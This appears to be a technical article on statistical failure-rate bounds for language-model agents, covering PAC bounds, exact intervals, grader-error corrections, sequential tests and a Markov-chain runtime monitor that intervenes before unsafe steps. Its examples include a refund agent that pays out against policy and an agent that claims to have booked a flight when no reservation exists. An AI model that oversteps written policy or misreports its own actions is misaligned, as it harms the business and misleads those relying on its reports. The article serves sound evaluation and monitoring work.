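# Statistical guarantees for language-model agents from finite execution traces: PAC-style bounds and their limits when behaviour changes

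## What is estimated: runs, traces and failure probabilities

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as calling a software tool or writing to a customer, reads the result, and chooses again until the task ends. An agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so one successful test gives little information about how often it fails. To obtain a statistical guarantee, an analyst runs the agent many times, records what happens, counts the failures, and computes a bound on the probability of failure that holds with a stated level of confidence.

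The best-known bounds of this kind are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term from machine learning theory. They assume almost nothing about how the agent works internally, but they require every run to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Runs of deployed agents may not meet this requirement, for example because of unannounced model updates or customers who adapt. Other statistical methods can handle runs that depend on one another or whose failure rate changes.

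### A run and its trace

An online shop might let an agent handle refund requests. The shop's written policy allows a refund only within 30 days of delivery, and only after the customer has confirmed the amount. In this example, a failure is a refund that violates the policy.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, defines an agent by four parts: the prompt, the tools, the language model with its version and sampling settings, and the orchestration logic that controls the order of steps. If the shop changes any of these, it has, for statistical purposes, a different agent with its own failure probability.

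*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for shop and airline agents of this sort, in which a second language model plays the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats each τ-bench task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a system whose full state the agent cannot see. The state consists of the shop's database and what the customer wants and has revealed so far. At each step the agent either calls a tool, which reads or changes the database, or sends a message, which the customer answers. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. The randomness of a run comes from the customer's replies and the agent's output, because a language model normally samples each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution it computes.

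A run is one complete attempt at a task, from a fixed starting state to an end or a cut-off. The trace is the finite record of that run. Suppose a customer writes that a $48 kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The agent calls a tool that confirms her identity, looks up the order and finds that it was delivered 41 days ago. It then fetches the policy, which sets a limit of 30 days, and tells her that the window has closed. She replies that she spent three weeks in hospital. The agent offers her $48, she accepts, the agent calls the refund tool, and the tool returns "processed". The trace contains all of these steps in order, with the arguments and output of every tool call. It also contains the outcome, which is that the database now lists the order as refunded. The outcome is recorded separately because the agent's messages can be wrong about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*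 gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database may hold no reservation.

### The requirement and the failure indicator

A requirement is a rule that every possible trace either keeps or breaks. The failure indicator Z is 1 if the run broke the requirement and 0 if it did not. For the kettle run, Z = 1 because the refund came 11 days late, regardless of how pleased the customer was.

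A bound on the failure probability bounds the probability that Z = 1, so any flaw in the rule for Z also affects the bound. Anthropic sketches a test for a similar refund task, with automatic checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket, all within ten turns. The kettle run would pass all of these checks if it ended with a confirmation and a closed ticket, because none compares the delivery date with the policy. Only a further check, in which a language model judges whether the reply was grounded in the policy, might catch the error. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the single correct one, which would catch the kettle refund. Their comparison would miss a refund that was due but that the agent issued without the customer's confirmation, a weakness they acknowledge. The rule can detect that breach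 only if it takes in the whole trace and not just its end.

The definition of Z also depends on the grader and the cut-off for each run. When a language model does the grading, its verdicts vary too, and Bhardwaj treats the agent and grader as one random process. The resulting bound applies to failures as judged by that grader. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents on the retail tasks of τ-bench's successor, limits each agent to 45 messages. With that limit, Z = 0 means only that no wrongful refund occurred within 45 messages.

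### The PAC statement

Let p be the probability that Z = 1 for one run. The shop does not know p. It performs n runs, records Z₁, …, Zₙ, and computes the observed failure rate p̂ = (Z₁ + … + Zₙ)/n. A PAC bound then has the form

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate p̂ lies within ε of the true rate p. In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the tolerance ε. For safety, usually only the upper bound on p matters, so the shop may prefer the weaker statement that p ≤ p̂ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

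Valiant (1984) introduced the idea in *A Theory of the Learnable* to study when a machine can learn a concept from examples without being explicitly programmed. The learner sees examples drawn from an unknown distribution and must produce a program that recognises the concept. A class of programs is learnable, in Valiant's definition, if some algorithm succeeds in a feasible number of steps for every program in the class and every distribution of examples. Success means that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm finds a program that never accepts a wrong case and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the right ones. The single parameter h controls both the size of the error and the chance that learning fails. Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and bounds now use ε for the error and δ for that chance.

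In that setting, a learner picks one hypothesis out of many because it fits the sample, so the guarantee has to allow for every hypothesis that might have fit by luck. The refund agent is a simpler case because the shop fixes the agent before the first run, and only its failure probability is unknown. But a developer faces Valiant's harder problem if they try twenty prompts, keep the one with the fewest failures, and report its failure rate from the same runs, since luck will have affected which prompt had the fewest failures.

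### What the confidence level refers to

*Probably approximately correct* (2014) explains the "probably" through a game. One player secretly chooses an interval of numbers and a way of generating samples. The other sees the labelled samples and guesses the interval. A guess is approximately correct if it would mislabel few future numbers. The guesser's method is PAC if her guess is usually approximately correct when they replay the whole game many times. The probability 1 − δ is a frequency across these replays, each with a new sample.

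Suppose the shop performs 3,000 independent runs and finds 60 wrongful refunds, so p̂ = 0.02. That is enough runs for ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.01, so the shop can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that p is at most 0.05. The 99 per cent describes the method, in that if a great many shops tested their agents this way, no more than about one in a hundred would get an estimate that was off by more than 0.03. The chance that the next refund request ends well is a separate quantity, 1 − p, which is 98 per cent if the estimate is exact and could be 95 per cent without contradicting the bound. Performing about 8,100 runs would reduce δ to one in a million with the same ε, but it would not change how often the agent makes wrongful refunds.

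Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes confidence, a score that a model attaches to one response, from validity, a property of a statistical procedure. Bhardwaj's PAC-style theorem for an agent's pass rate on a single test scenario is worded roughly as follows: if the agent passes the test at threshold θ, its true pass rate is at least θ minus a small tolerance, with probability at least 1 − α (his α plays the role of δ). The proof shows that the test rarely passes a bad agent, though a reader could take the theorem to give the probability that a given certificate is correct. An agent whose true pass rate is 60 per cent will almost never pass at a threshold of 90 per cent, but whenever it does, the certificate is false.

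### Coins that stay the same and coins that change

The shop's calculation treated the 3,000 values of Z like tosses of one coin. Tosses are independent if the result of one does not change the odds of the others, and identically distributed if each has the same probability of heads. Tosses with both properties are called i.i.d. A sequence is stationary if any stretch of it has the same joint distribution as an equally long stretch that starts later. Every i.i.d. sequence is stationary, but the reverse does not hold.

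Tosses of a fair coin are random, because nobody can predict the next one, and stationary, because the probability of heads is the same on the thousandth toss as on the first. If someone bent the coin slightly after every toss, the probability of heads might rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over a thousand tosses. The tosses could still be independent, but they would no longer be identically distributed, so the sequence would not be stationary.

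Dependence can also occur without any change in the distribution. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and reports the face, then before each later report tosses it again with probability 0.1 and otherwise repeats the previous face. Every report has probability 0.5 of heads, and the sequence is stationary. But the reports come in long streaks, so 1,000 of them estimate the share of heads only about as precisely as 53 independent tosses. An analyst who treated them as 1,000 independent tosses would report a far smaller ε than the data justify.

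An agent's random choice of tokens corresponds to the toss. This choice alone makes runs random but not non-stationary. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, however, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) infer non-stationarity from the fact that identical instructions can yield different plans. Each step inside a run depends on the steps before it, but this does not affect the shop's count, because a whole run contributes a single value of Z.

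### Four failure rates

"The failure probability of the agent" can mean at least four things, and statistical methods for agents differ mainly in which one they bound. In the table, pᵢ is the conditional failure probability of run i, which is the probability that the run fails given everything that happened in earlier runs.

| Target | In symbols | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-task rate | p(x) = Pr(Z = 1 on task x) | How often the kettle request, replayed from the same starting state, ends in a wrongful refund |
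| Task-distribution rate | p(D) = the average of p(x) over tasks x drawn from D | How often a request drawn at random from the shop's customers does |
| Past-run average | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | The average chance of failure that the first n runs had, each at its own time |
| Next-run probability | pₙ₊₁ | The chance that the coming request ends in a wrongful refund, given all that has happened |

An agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61 per cent of attempts. Its chance of completing the same task in all of eight independent attempts, averaged over the tasks, was about 25 per cent. If every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, that figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. The model therefore completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

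A task-distribution rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out on 20 per cent of late requests from customers who plead, and on 0.1 per cent of all other requests. If one real request in ten is a late request from a pleading customer, the task-distribution rate is about 2 per cent. If half the requests in a test suite are of this kind, the rate is about 10 per cent, which is correct for the test suite but not for real requests.

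NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same separation for question-and-answer benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is measured on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy covers the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the random selection of benchmark questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Repeating the same questions does not remove this extra uncertainty. If the shop runs 30 requests 100 times each, it has 3,000 runs but only 30 draws from its population of customers. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026) therefore states its independence assumption separately for the inputs and for the repeated runs on each input.

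The past-run average is the average probability of failure across the shop's past runs, so the shop must estimate it even after counting its failures. With the bent coin, an analyst who sees 610 heads in a thousand tosses knows that count exactly but still has to infer the average probability of heads, which was about 0.6. The past-run average makes sense as a target even when no single p exists, and it suits Xie's description of a deployed system, in which each response comes from a distribution that may depend on the entire history and may itself change.

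If requests are i.i.d. draws from D and the agent neither changes nor carries anything over between runs, then every pᵢ equals p(D), and the last three rows of the table are equal. Without those conditions, they can differ. Bhardwaj opens with the example of a support agent that routes 93 per cent of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71 per cent by Wednesday, after the provider has silently replaced the underlying model. With equal numbers of runs from before and after the change, the average failure probability over past runs is 18 per cent, and a correct bound will enclose it, but the next ticket has a failure probability of 29 per cent. More runs from before the change would make the estimate of Monday's 7 per cent failure rate more precise but would not help estimate the new rate. That requires runs from after the change or an assumption about how far the rate can move.

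## Bounding a failure rate from independent runs

The shop now wants to use its count of wrongful refunds to calculate an upper limit on p, the probability that a run fails. We assume throughout this section that the runs are i.i.d.

### Hoeffding's inequality

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its expected value. For the observed failure rate p̂ in n runs it reads

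Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The proof first bounds the probability that p̂ is too low by at least ε, which is the dangerous error for a safety claim. For any λ > 0, p − p̂ ≥ ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(p − Zᵢ)) ≥ exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Independence matters in the next step, because it makes the mean of this exponential a product of n factors, one per run. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), since p − Zᵢ has mean zero and its two possible values are 1 apart. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that p̂ is too high, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

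Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, the shop needs 185 runs for ε = 0.1 and 738 runs for ε = 0.05, because halving ε quadruples the number of runs. Reducing δ has a much smaller effect. With ε = 0.05, making δ a hundred times smaller only raises the number from 738 to 1,659. If the shop needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, it can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), and then 600 runs are enough for ε = 0.05 at δ = 0.05.

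Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, where outcomes vary most. The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at p = 0.02, so the bound is much wider than it needs to be for an agent that seldom fails. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, state Hoeffding's bound for the risk of an agent and set beside it the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance s² observed in the sample:

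p ≤ p̂ + √(2s²·ln(3/δ)/n) + 3·ln(3/δ)/n.

The shop's agent made 60 wrongful refunds in 3,000 runs. At 99 per cent confidence, the Bernstein bound lowers the upper limit on the wrongful-refund rate from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

### The exact interval and runs without a failure

When every outcome is either 0 or 1, the shop can do better still, because the number of failures in n i.i.d. runs follows the binomial distribution exactly. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson used this in 1934 to construct an interval that needs no approximation. Suppose the shop has seen x failures. The upper limit p⁺ is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have had a chance of only δ/2:

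Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n,k)·(p⁺)ᵏ·(1 − p⁺)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ/2.

The lower limit solves the matching equation for x or more failures. For 60 failures in 3,000 runs, the 99 per cent interval runs from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. If only the upper limit matters, the shop can allocate all of δ to it by replacing δ/2 with δ.

With no failures at all, the sum has a single term, (1 − p⁺)ⁿ = δ, and the upper limit is

p⁺ = 1 − δ^(1/n).

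For large n this is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the refund agent completes 30 runs without a wrongful refund, the shop can conclude only that p is below about 9.5 per cent. An agent that fails once in a hundred runs would pass this test 74 per cent of the time. The limit falls to 1 per cent after 300 clean runs and to 1 in 10,000 after about 30,000.

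| Upper limit on p (95% confidence) | Runs needed, none failing | Runs needed under Hoeffding's bound, none failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

The gap between the columns widens because the exact limit shrinks like 1/n while Hoeffding's shrinks like 1/√n.

These figures assume that no run fails. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for the agent to have a fair chance of meeting it. If the refund agent's true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the rate the shop wants to rule out, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so 30,000 runs would cost between $150,000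 and $450,000. The much simpler runs in his own experiments cost about three cents each, or about $900 for 30,000.

The 30,000 runs must also use fresh requests rather than repeats of a few. A later section covers how much of the rule still holds when runs depend on one another.

### Rare harms and the tree of possible responses

When no sampled run fails, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the failure rate is zero however many runs there are, so the sample cannot be used to determine whether the failure is possible at all. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower limit above zero without waiting for a harmful response to occur by chance.

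They fix one prompt, one language model and its sampling settings, and a maximum response length of 128 tokens. An automatic check labels each response as harmful or harmless, and p is the probability that one response to this prompt is harmful. This is a fixed-task rate, but for a single reply rather than a run with tools. If the check labels a partial response harmful, it must keep that label whatever text is added later.

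The model's possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and the model assigns a probability to every branch. The probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the first three tokens on one path have probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, and the text is harmful by the third token. Every continuation is harmful too, so this path contributes 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0001 to p. A second harmful path elsewhere in the tree, with probability 0.00003, raises the total to 0.00013. The probabilities add because no response can follow both paths. The total is a lower bound on p, and it needs no δ because it does not depend on random sampling.

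The full tree is too large to explore, so Nazeri and colleagues search it selectively, giving priority to branches that look both probable and likely to turn harmful. They choose branches with a heuristic that has no guarantees, but the bound remains valid even when the choice is poor. A poor choice only wastes computation and lowers the bound.

In their experiments, each method could generate 1,000 tokens per setting, and the prompts were requests for dangerous or illegal information. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in any tabulated setting. For Microsoft's Phi-4, 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen complete responses, so the 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to roughly 26 per cent. The tree search found harmful branches for Phi-4 at every temperature except the lowest. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens.) The total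 probability of these branches, which is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, was at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. For Meta's small model Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bounds were much higher, up to 1.3 in a million on one of three prompts, and the upper limits from sampling were between 4 and 12 per cent.

Even the smallest of these positive lower bounds, 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4, proves that the model can produce the harmful text. But that is three responses in 100 trillion, and the true rate could lie anywhere between it and the sampled upper limit, so the bound does not show that the risk matters in practice.

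The method multiplies the model's token probabilities, so it can't be used through a service that returns only text. The sum also gives no upper bound, because it counts only the harmful branches found so far, and the unexplored ones could contain any amount of further harm.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), later revised to include a comparison with this method, also accounts for responses it has not explored. It adds up the probability of responses found acceptable, the probability of those that break the rule, and the unresolved remainder. It obtains an upper bound by assuming that the whole remainder breaks the rule. The paper tests five open-weight models on 300 prompts per task and calls a prompt risky if the model breaks the rule on it with a probability above 10 per cent. On prompts meant to draw out toxic text, the method certified as risky up to 7.6 times as many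 prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. On code security, it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided for each model, even though responses were at most 32 tokens long. The number of branches grows quickly with response length.

Wadhwa and colleagues then combine the two kinds of bound. They draw the 300 prompts at random from a large set of adversarial prompts, count how many they can certify as risky, and apply the Clopper-Pearson interval to that count. For the task of leaking private email addresses, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the full set are risky for each of the five models. Sampling error comes only from the choice of prompts, because the bound for each prompt is certain.

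Neither method carries over easily to the refund agent, because its runs include messages from customers and nobody knows the probability that a customer will mention three weeks in hospital. The shop therefore has to rely on sampling for whole runs.

### Choosing among several versions

All the sampling bounds so far assume that the shop chose its agent before looking at the results. Suppose instead that it writes 100 versions of the prompt, each with a true failure rate of 5 per cent, tests each one on 100 requests and keeps the best. Each version has only a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing its test without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 45 per cent. The zero-failure rule would then give that version an upper limit of 3 per cent, which is below its true failure rate.

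The remedy is to make all k bounds hold at once. The probability that at least one of k events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the k estimates is off by ε or more is at most 2k·exp(−2nε²). The shop replaces 2/δ by 2k/δ, and the half-width of the interval becomes

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 runs per version and δ = 0.05, the half-width grows from 0.043 for a single version to 0.064 for 100. The increase is small because k appears inside a logarithm. To get back to 0.043, the shop would need about 2,250 runs of each version. In the example with 100 clean runs, the same correction replaces δ with δ/k and raises the upper limit from 3 to 7.3 per cent, which is above the true rate of 5 per cent.

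Choosing the winner on one set of runs and then testing it on a fresh set often takes fewer runs than applying the correction. The fresh runs played no part in the choice, so the ordinary bound applies to them, and 1,000 extra runs of the winner give a half-width of 0.043. The correction is useful when the shop wants to compare all the versions or cannot do more runs. In either case, k has to include every version the shop tried and might have chosen, including those it abandoned.

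### Errors of the automatic grader

Reading 3,000 traces by hand takes a long time, so the shop might let a second language model decide which runs broke the refund policy. Let t be the grader's true positive rate, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false positive rate, the share of sound runs that it flags by mistake. The rate of flagged runs is then

r = t·p + f·(1 − p).

If 2 per cent of runs fail (p), and the grader flags 90 per cent of bad runs (t) and 5 per cent of sound ones (f), it flags 6.7 per cent of all runs, more than three times the real failure rate. The excess comes from sound runs flagged by mistake, because there are 49 sound runs for every bad one. More runs make the estimate of 6.7 per cent more precise but don't move it closer to 2 per cent. Bhardwaj describes the problem by multiplying the agent's probability of being correct by the grader's, which leaves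 out the bad runs that the grader passes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. Solving the equation for p gives

p = (r − f) / (t − f),

which in the example is (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02. The direction of the bias depends on the failure rate. This grader overstates p whenever p is below f/(f + 1 − t), here one third, and understates it above that. A grader that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all failures always understates p, and 300 runs without a flag then bound the failure rate at 2 per cent instead of 1.

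The shop has to estimate t and f from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty that grading more runs automatically cannot remove. In Lee and colleagues' formula, the variance of the corrected estimate has three terms, one each for the graded runs, the human-labelled failures and the human-labelled sound runs, over a denominator of (t − f)². Suppose people have labelled 200 sound runs and 50 failures. With 3,000 graded runs, the corrected estimate is 2 per cent, plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from zero to about 5.6 per cent. A perfect grader would have given a margin of half a percentage point, and nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty in f.

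Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. If the limit on the true rate is 5 per cent, the limit on the share of runs flagged is f + (t − f) × 0.05, or 9.25 per cent for this grader. They then lower this second limit to allow for errors in the estimates of t and f. Their guarantee against certifying a bad model is approximate because it relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be imprecise when failures are rare. They also warn against using the same labelled data to choose the grader, since choosing among graders needs the same kind of correction as choosing among versions.

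Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using the grader improves on a test that uses only the human labels. For the refund agent, with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, a limit of 5 per cent and a grader that catches 90 per cent of failures, the condition holds only if f is below about 0.5 per cent. If f is 5 per cent, the shop would do better to use the human labels alone. Automatic grading helps most when failures are common or false alarms are very rare. In a safety test of a good agent, failures are usually not common, and false alarms may not be very rare either.

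The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the runs it grades as on the runs that people labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines comparisons of two models that use a single estimate of t and f for both. Any difference in the grader's error rates between the models biases the comparison, and the bias is magnified by 1/(t − f). On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one grader had a t − f of about 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one case Fiedler reports, the shared correction led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A team that measured its grader's errors on last year's agent should therefore measure them again on the new one. The same problem arises if the grader itself changes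 over time.

### Certificates for the grader

If the shop trains its own grader, the selection problem is much more severe, because training picks one grader from an enormous number of possible ones. The union bound above split δ equally among k versions. PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of results from learning theory, allow unequal shares that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. For example, the analyst can give larger shares to graders with shorter descriptions. A grader that can be described in b bits gets a share of roughly δ/2ᵇ, so the ln(1/δ) term in the bound grows by about 0.69 for each bit. Picking one of k versions takes log₂ k bits, so each version gets a share of δ/k, as in the union bound.

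Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to guardrail models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing guardrail and count only the bits needed to describe how training changes it. With a standard fine-tuning method, the description takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labelled examples, and the resulting bound on the error rate is an uninformative 100 per cent. Their most compressed method can shrink the description to as little as 80 bits for a guardrail with 8 billion parameters. Across five guardrails, this method gives bounds on BeaverTails of between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the error rate on test data is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with standard fine-tuning.

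A practical advantage is that the same labelled examples can be used to train the grader and to compute the certificate. Lamb and colleagues obtain informative bounds on a dataset of only 792 examples, where setting some aside for testing would hurt training. But the certificate covers the grader's overall error rate, not t and f separately. The flagged rate r can differ from the true rate p by at most that overall error, so a certificate of 17 per cent places p only within 17 points of r. This may be useful for deciding whether to deploy a guardrail, but it is far too coarse to support a claim that the refund agent fails on 2 per cent of requests. The certificate also holds only for responses from the same generator under the same settings, so a new version of the agent needs a new certificate.

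### Stopping early

Hoeffding's bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval require the shop to fix the number of runs in advance. If it checks the limit after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good, each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result, and the stated confidence no longer holds. But fixing the number in advance wastes runs when an agent is plainly good or bad after a few dozen.

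Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the shop check the results after every run. The shop first chooses a failure rate it would accept, say 1 per cent, and one it would not, say 5 per cent. It then tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 5 per cent failure rate to their probability at 1 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. Each successful run multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5. The shop rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 19, accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs it again.

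The thresholds 19 and 1/19 correspond to error rates of about 5 per cent in each direction. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the expected value of the ratio after the next run equals its present value, because 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) + 0.01 × 5 = 1. A non-negative quantity with this property that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19, however often it is checked. The same argument applied to the reciprocal of the ratio limits the chance of accepting an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time.

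An agent without failures passes this test after 72 runs, and one with two failures in its first eight runs is rejected immediately. The average length, by Wald's formulas, is about 107 runs if the true rate is 1 per cent and about 64 if it is 5 per cent, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 181. An individual test can take more than 181 runs, especially if the true rate is between 1 and 5 per cent. The result is a decision between the two rates, not an estimate, so a shop that accepts the agent has evidence against 5 per cent but no interval for p.

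Another way to stop early is the Bayesian rule that *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes for evaluations of language models. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate and updates it with each result, and the updated distribution is the same whatever the reason for stopping. Its validity depends on the prior, however, and conclusions given 95 per cent probability will not necessarily be correct in 95 per cent of repeated tests. The paper also warns that drift in the model, or choosing test items based on earlier results, may undermine the decision to stop.

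Bhardwaj's AgentAssay uses Wald's test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the required threshold, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and otherwise gets the verdict "inconclusive". With a threshold of 85 per cent and an observed success rate of 90 per cent, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200. The "inconclusive" verdict keeps a developer from mistaking a small test without a clear result for a success.

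Bhardwaj's experiments covered 7,605 trials with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the part that compared how many trials each test needed, the sequential test stopped after 22, which is 78 per cent fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. But every one of these trials succeeded. When nothing fails, the ratio takes the same path each time, so the sequential test always stopped at 22. The experiment therefore measured how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails, not how well it catches one that has got worse. Neither test detected a change, because the success rate had not changed. The shorter test also supports a weaker conclusion. By the zero-failure rule, 22 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 12.7 per cent, and 100 put it below 3 per cent.

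AgentAssay's 86 per cent detection rate, another of its headline figures, comes from comparing "fingerprints" of traces, which record features such as which tools the agent called, how many steps it took and what they cost. A changed fingerprint may be a useful warning, but an agent can call different tools and fail just as often as before.

The claimed saving of 100 per cent comes from reusing recorded traces and making no new runs. These traces can show which tools past runs used and whether any run broke a rule that the shop has only now written down. They cannot give the failure rate of a new version, which has no traces yet. Bhardwaj accepts this limit in his theorem. Old traces can supply the baseline, which halves the number of new runs in a comparison, but the developer still has to run the new version.

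## Learning a Markov chain from traces

The bounds in the previous section use only the failure indicator from each run. An analyst can instead use all the recorded steps to estimate how the agent moves from one situation to the next, and then calculate the probability of failure from the resulting model. The shop can also use the model to estimate how likely a run is to fail from the point it has reached, and step in before the refund goes out.

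The usual model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has finitely many states and a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. The next state depends only on the present one, so earlier events in the run matter only if the present state records them.

### How ProbGuard builds and uses a chain

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a chain of this kind from an agent's traces. Wang and Sun first posted the paper in August 2025 and renamed the monitor ProbGuard in a 2026 revision.

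ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, which it takes from the safety rule. For the refund agent there could be three: the order arrived more than 30 days ago, the customer has confirmed the amount, and the agent has issued a refund. The kettle run starts in state (1, 0, 0), because only the first condition is true. It moves to (1, 1, 0) when the customer confirms the $48 and to (1, 1, 1), an unsafe state, when the agent issues the refund. The model leaves out everything else in the conversation, including the three weeks in hospital.

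The monitor then counts how often the traces move from each state i to each state j. A developer supplies a rule that excludes impossible moves, such as a late order becoming punctual. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every remaining move, a technique known as Laplace smoothing, and estimates the probability of the move as

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from i to j, nᵢ the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ the number of possible successors of i. Without smoothing, a move that never occurs in the traces would get probability zero, and the model would treat any failure that depends on it as impossible. But smoothing also creates risk estimates where there is little evidence. If the traces visit a state 20 times without a wrongful refund, and the state has three possible successors, the estimated probability of a wrongful refund at the next step is 1/23,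 or 4.3 per cent.

Once the chain is complete, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the probability of eventual failure from every state. This probability is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose that, at each step of a late request, the agent has a 70 per cent chance of continuing the conversation, a 26 per cent chance of ending it with a refusal, and a 4 per cent chance of getting the customer to accept an offer. After an accepted offer, the agent pays, which is the failure, in 75 per cent of cases and refuses in the rest. The failure probability x at the start then satisfies x = 0.7x + 0.04 × 0.75, so x is 10 per cent, compared with 75 per cent once the customer has accepted an offer.

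The user sets a threshold θ, the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe for the rest of the run. With θ = 0.5, ProbGuard would let the refund agent proceed at the start, where that probability is 0.9, and intervene after the accepted offer, where it is 0.25. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt and let it continue, an option Wang and Sun call "reflect". In one of their examples, a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The computed probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning with the rule, the current state and the risky move, which the agent can still ignore.

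### How small errors grow

The shop can only estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors in its estimates can produce a much larger error in the failure probability. Suppose a customer with a late order keeps arguing. At each step, the argument continues with probability 0.9, ends in a correct refusal with probability 0.09, and ends in a wrongful refund with probability 0.01. The failure probability x satisfies x = 0.9x + 0.01, so it is 10 per cent. If the probability of a refusal is really 0.085 and that of a wrongful refund 0.015, the failure probability is 15 per cent. The half-point error in the transitions becomes a five-point error in the result because an average run goes through this state ten times, and the extra risk applies each time.

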